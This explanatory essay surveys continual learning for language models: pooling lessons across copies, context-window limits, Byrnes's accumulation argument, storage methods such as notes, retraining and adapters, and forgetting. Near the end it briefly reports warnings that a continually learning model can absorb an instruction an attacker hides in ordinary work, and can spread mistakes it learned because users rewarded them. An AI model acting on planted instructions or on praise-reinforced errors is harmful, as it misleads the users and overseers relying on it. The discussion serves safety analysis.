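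Unlike a person, a model that learned on the job could have copies working as accountants, lawyers and engineers, and then combine what they had learned. One model would in effect be learning every job at once. Patel thinks this could lead to something like superintelligence without any better algorithms. He credits the researcher Beren Millidge with a more specific version, in which specialised agents do the work and regularly send what they learn to a central model, which trains on it in batches.

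Patel himself expects diminishing returns. The first thousand copies working as consultants would learn a lot, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see nothing new. Suppose consulting involves a million kinds of problem, with the second most common coming up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The 1,000 most common kinds then account for 52% of all cases. Learning the next 9,000 covers another 16%, and covering 16% more after that takes another 90,000, ten times as many. But a rare problem can still be serious, like the online shop's double charge, which most customers never met because it happened only on slow connections.

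Some lessons are also of no use to anyone else. Patel describes a dinner with a biologist who checks microscope slides to decide whether a dot is an immune cell or only resembles one. An AI researcher there said he could easily train a model to do that. But the training would have to fit the way her laboratory prepares its slides, and next week she would have a different small task. Pooling lessons helps with the work that many jobs share, but a large part of any job is specific to one workplace.

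Pooling lessons from many copies of a model does not make those lessons true. If a thousand copies learned the same mistake because customers thanked them for it, merging the copies would spread the mistake to every other job.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks Patel is asking for the wrong thing. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025), he argues that language models will learn continually, though not as people do, just as aeroplanes fly without being built like birds. Models already learn a lot from the text they are given. He expects that more context, better memory features and larger systems will make this indistinguishable from human learning. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who asked Patel how adapting to a new task differs from learning on the fly.

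Over a single working day, the difference may not matter. Over six months, storage becomes a problem. A model's *context window* is the text it can take into account at once, and the model keeps temporary numbers for every token in it. According to Patel, Llama 3 70B, an older open model, needs 320 kilobytes per token. An hour of video comes to about a million tokens, so storing the numbers for it would take about 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model. Engineers have found several ways to shrink this, but Patel also argues that forgetting most of their working lives and keeping a few useful habits and ideas helps people generalise.

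### Can a model imitate learning?

Accumulation is the third part of Steven Byrnes's account of progress, after generating ideas and selecting among them. He argues that a language model with fixed parameters can't accumulate much, however long its context window.

Byrnes's first example is a program that learns the video game Breakout. It begins by moving at random, and its parameters change after each batch of experience until it plays well. Suppose a developer trains a language-model-style network to predict the program's moves throughout its training, then fixes the network's parameters. The network will probably be able to play as badly as the program did at first and as well as it did at the end. With more practice, the program would have kept improving, but Byrnes thinks the network would not improve past the point where the program stopped. The program improves by changing its parameters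 over millions of steps, and the network would have to reproduce the effect of those changes in its temporary numbers. The only practical way to find out what a learning program would know after millions more steps is to run those steps.

Byrnes's second example is a thought experiment about linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. Developers remove everything related to the subject from a model's training text. After training, they put several good textbooks in the model's context window and ask hard questions that the books don't answer directly. A person who knew no linear algebra could answer them after weeks or months of study. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

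The reason is that a model produces each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, each building on the one before. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding how to multiply a vector by a matrix, which requires knowing what a matrix is. If each new idea took ten layers, a model with 100 layers could work through ten such ideas in sequence before producing a token. For the next token, it starts again at the first layer with the same parameters. It can write notes, but according to Byrnes these only add to the textbook, and the model will understand them no better than the rest. The human student's notes help her because her brain has changed since she began studying, and they would have been of little use to her on the first day.

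Other participants in the discussion disagreed. One pointed out that writing a token carries a conclusion from the last layer back to the first. A model that had worked out what a matrix is could write an explanation suited to itself, and later passes could start from that explanation instead of the whole chain of reasoning. Reinforcement learning could reward explanations that helped and teach the model to notice when it had not understood something. Byrnes answered that no explanation is good enough to make eigenvectors clear in a single pass. The participant accepted that the process might be slow and messy, but said the history of linear algebra was too. He also thought automating AI research may not require many deep new concepts, because the field already has most of the ones it needs.

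Another reply was that developers could change the parameters. A developer can let a model learn something in context, then train it to behave the same way without the context. Some networks turn a document directly into a small set of added parameters, which avoids a long training run. Byrnes doesn't rule out that some such method will work. He expects real continual learning to arrive eventually and to involve changing parameters.

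His argument is convincing about pure imitation, but it doesn't rule out most of what developers do, which combines notes, reinforcement learning and retraining. It is also untested, because nobody has trained a large model without linear algebra. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that a model can build a very long argument out of new intermediate results when a proof checker catches its errors. It is less clear whether the proof needed ideas as new to the model as matrices would be to the model in the thought experiment.

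### Where to store a lesson

Suppose the shop's model has learned from the bank records that this payment company ignores order numbers and requires a special request key. A developer could store that lesson in several places.

The simplest method is a note that the model reads before each job. A single sentence would prevent the mistake from the next repair onwards, and the owner can read, correct or delete it. Notes work less well for skills, as with the saxophone, and summaries lose detail. Patel found that a coding agent sometimes undid an improvement they had worked hard on together, because its summary of the session had left out the reason for the change.

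Alternatively, the developer could collect successful sessions from many customers and add them to the next model's training data, perhaps once a month. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* accepts that this might produce very powerful coding agents but doesn't count it as continual learning. This approach can teach skills that no note could convey, but the shop has to wait for the next model, and one shop's session would hardly affect that model.

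New training can also damage old abilities, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Sources disagree about how much this affects large models. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, says forgetting is no less inevitable in modern models and mentions some evidence that it gets worse with size. Andrew Lampinen's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) cites studies in which larger and pretrained models forget less. He adds that developers train language models in several very different stages, which could not work if each stage wiped out the one before. His argument is stronger, and it suggests that the losses in Kongsilp's tiny customer-service models may exaggerate the problem. Lampinen thinks the harder task is to make old lessons speed up new ones, as a mathematician's hundredth concept comes more easily than the first.

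Live reinforcement learning, such as Cursor's five-hour cycle for Composer, shortens the wait. But as Patel notes, each update needs a lot of data, so the method works for lessons that come from a whole population of users at once, such as which edits programmers accept, and not for lessons from a single shop, which produces far too little data.

For lessons that belong to one customer, a developer can train an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters added to the unchanged model. Each adapter takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, according to Transformer. Adapters are good for modest changes, but no number of them will remake the model for a very different subject. Fully retraining a model for each customer would allow bigger changes but cost much more. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel estimates that one set of parameters runs efficiently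 only when it handles over 2,000 streams of text at once, so a private model for one person could need 100 times as much computing for the same work. A large company could have enough simultaneous use to run its own model efficiently.

| Method | What it keeps | What it loses | What privacy allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in context | Facts, instructions and reasons, from the next job onwards | Skills that are hard to put into words, and whatever a summary leaves out | The notes can stay with the customer, who can delete them |
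| Periodic retraining | Skills and facts that many sessions share | Local details, recent events and possibly some older skills | The developer needs permission to use the sessions and can't easily take one customer's influence out again |
| Live reinforcement learning | Habits that earn a reward from many users | Rare lessons, and the explanation behind each reward | The same permission, with only hours to screen out private or malicious material |
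| Per-user adapters | One customer's style and routine tasks | Large new skills, and everything other customers have taught | The developer can keep the adapter separate and delete it on request |

The most private methods are therefore the worst for sharing lessons. Many companies would refuse to share anyway, because their knowledge sets them apart from competitors, and AI vendors currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Forethought thinks that high enough payments, or adapters for one company's exclusive use, will persuade many of these companies. Patel expects AI companies to offer discounts to customers who share their sessions, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who don't. He also warns that a model that learns from everyone can learn from an attacker, who might hide an instruction in ordinary-looking work. If the model changes every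 day, its pre-release test results no longer describe the model people are using.

Newer methods could get more out of a single session. In *self-distillation*, the developer trains the original model to make the predictions it would have made with the whole session in its context. This needs no separate reward, and every token carries some information, whereas reinforcement learning may reduce a week's work to one number. Patel also imagines models that "dream" by building a simulation of a customer's work and practising in it overnight. Both methods could teach a model its own misunderstandings, such as the false belief about order numbers, because the session or the simulation may contain them. As a safeguard, Patel suggests that the user give a thumbs up or down at the end of a week, and that the model keep what it learned only after a thumbs up. Judging the work after a week is better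 than judging it after a minute, but the shop's owner would still have approved the faulty repair.

A developer also needs to check that the stored experience helps. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026) recommends running each system twice, once with its memory intact and once with a reset before every task, and subtracting the second score from the first. If one system scores 70 both ways and another scores 60 with its memory and 45 without, only the second has learned from experience, even though the first scores higher.

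The shop's lesson would also need editing before anyone shared it. Another payment company may well discard repeated order numbers, so a central model that learned never to rely on this would be wrong about that company.
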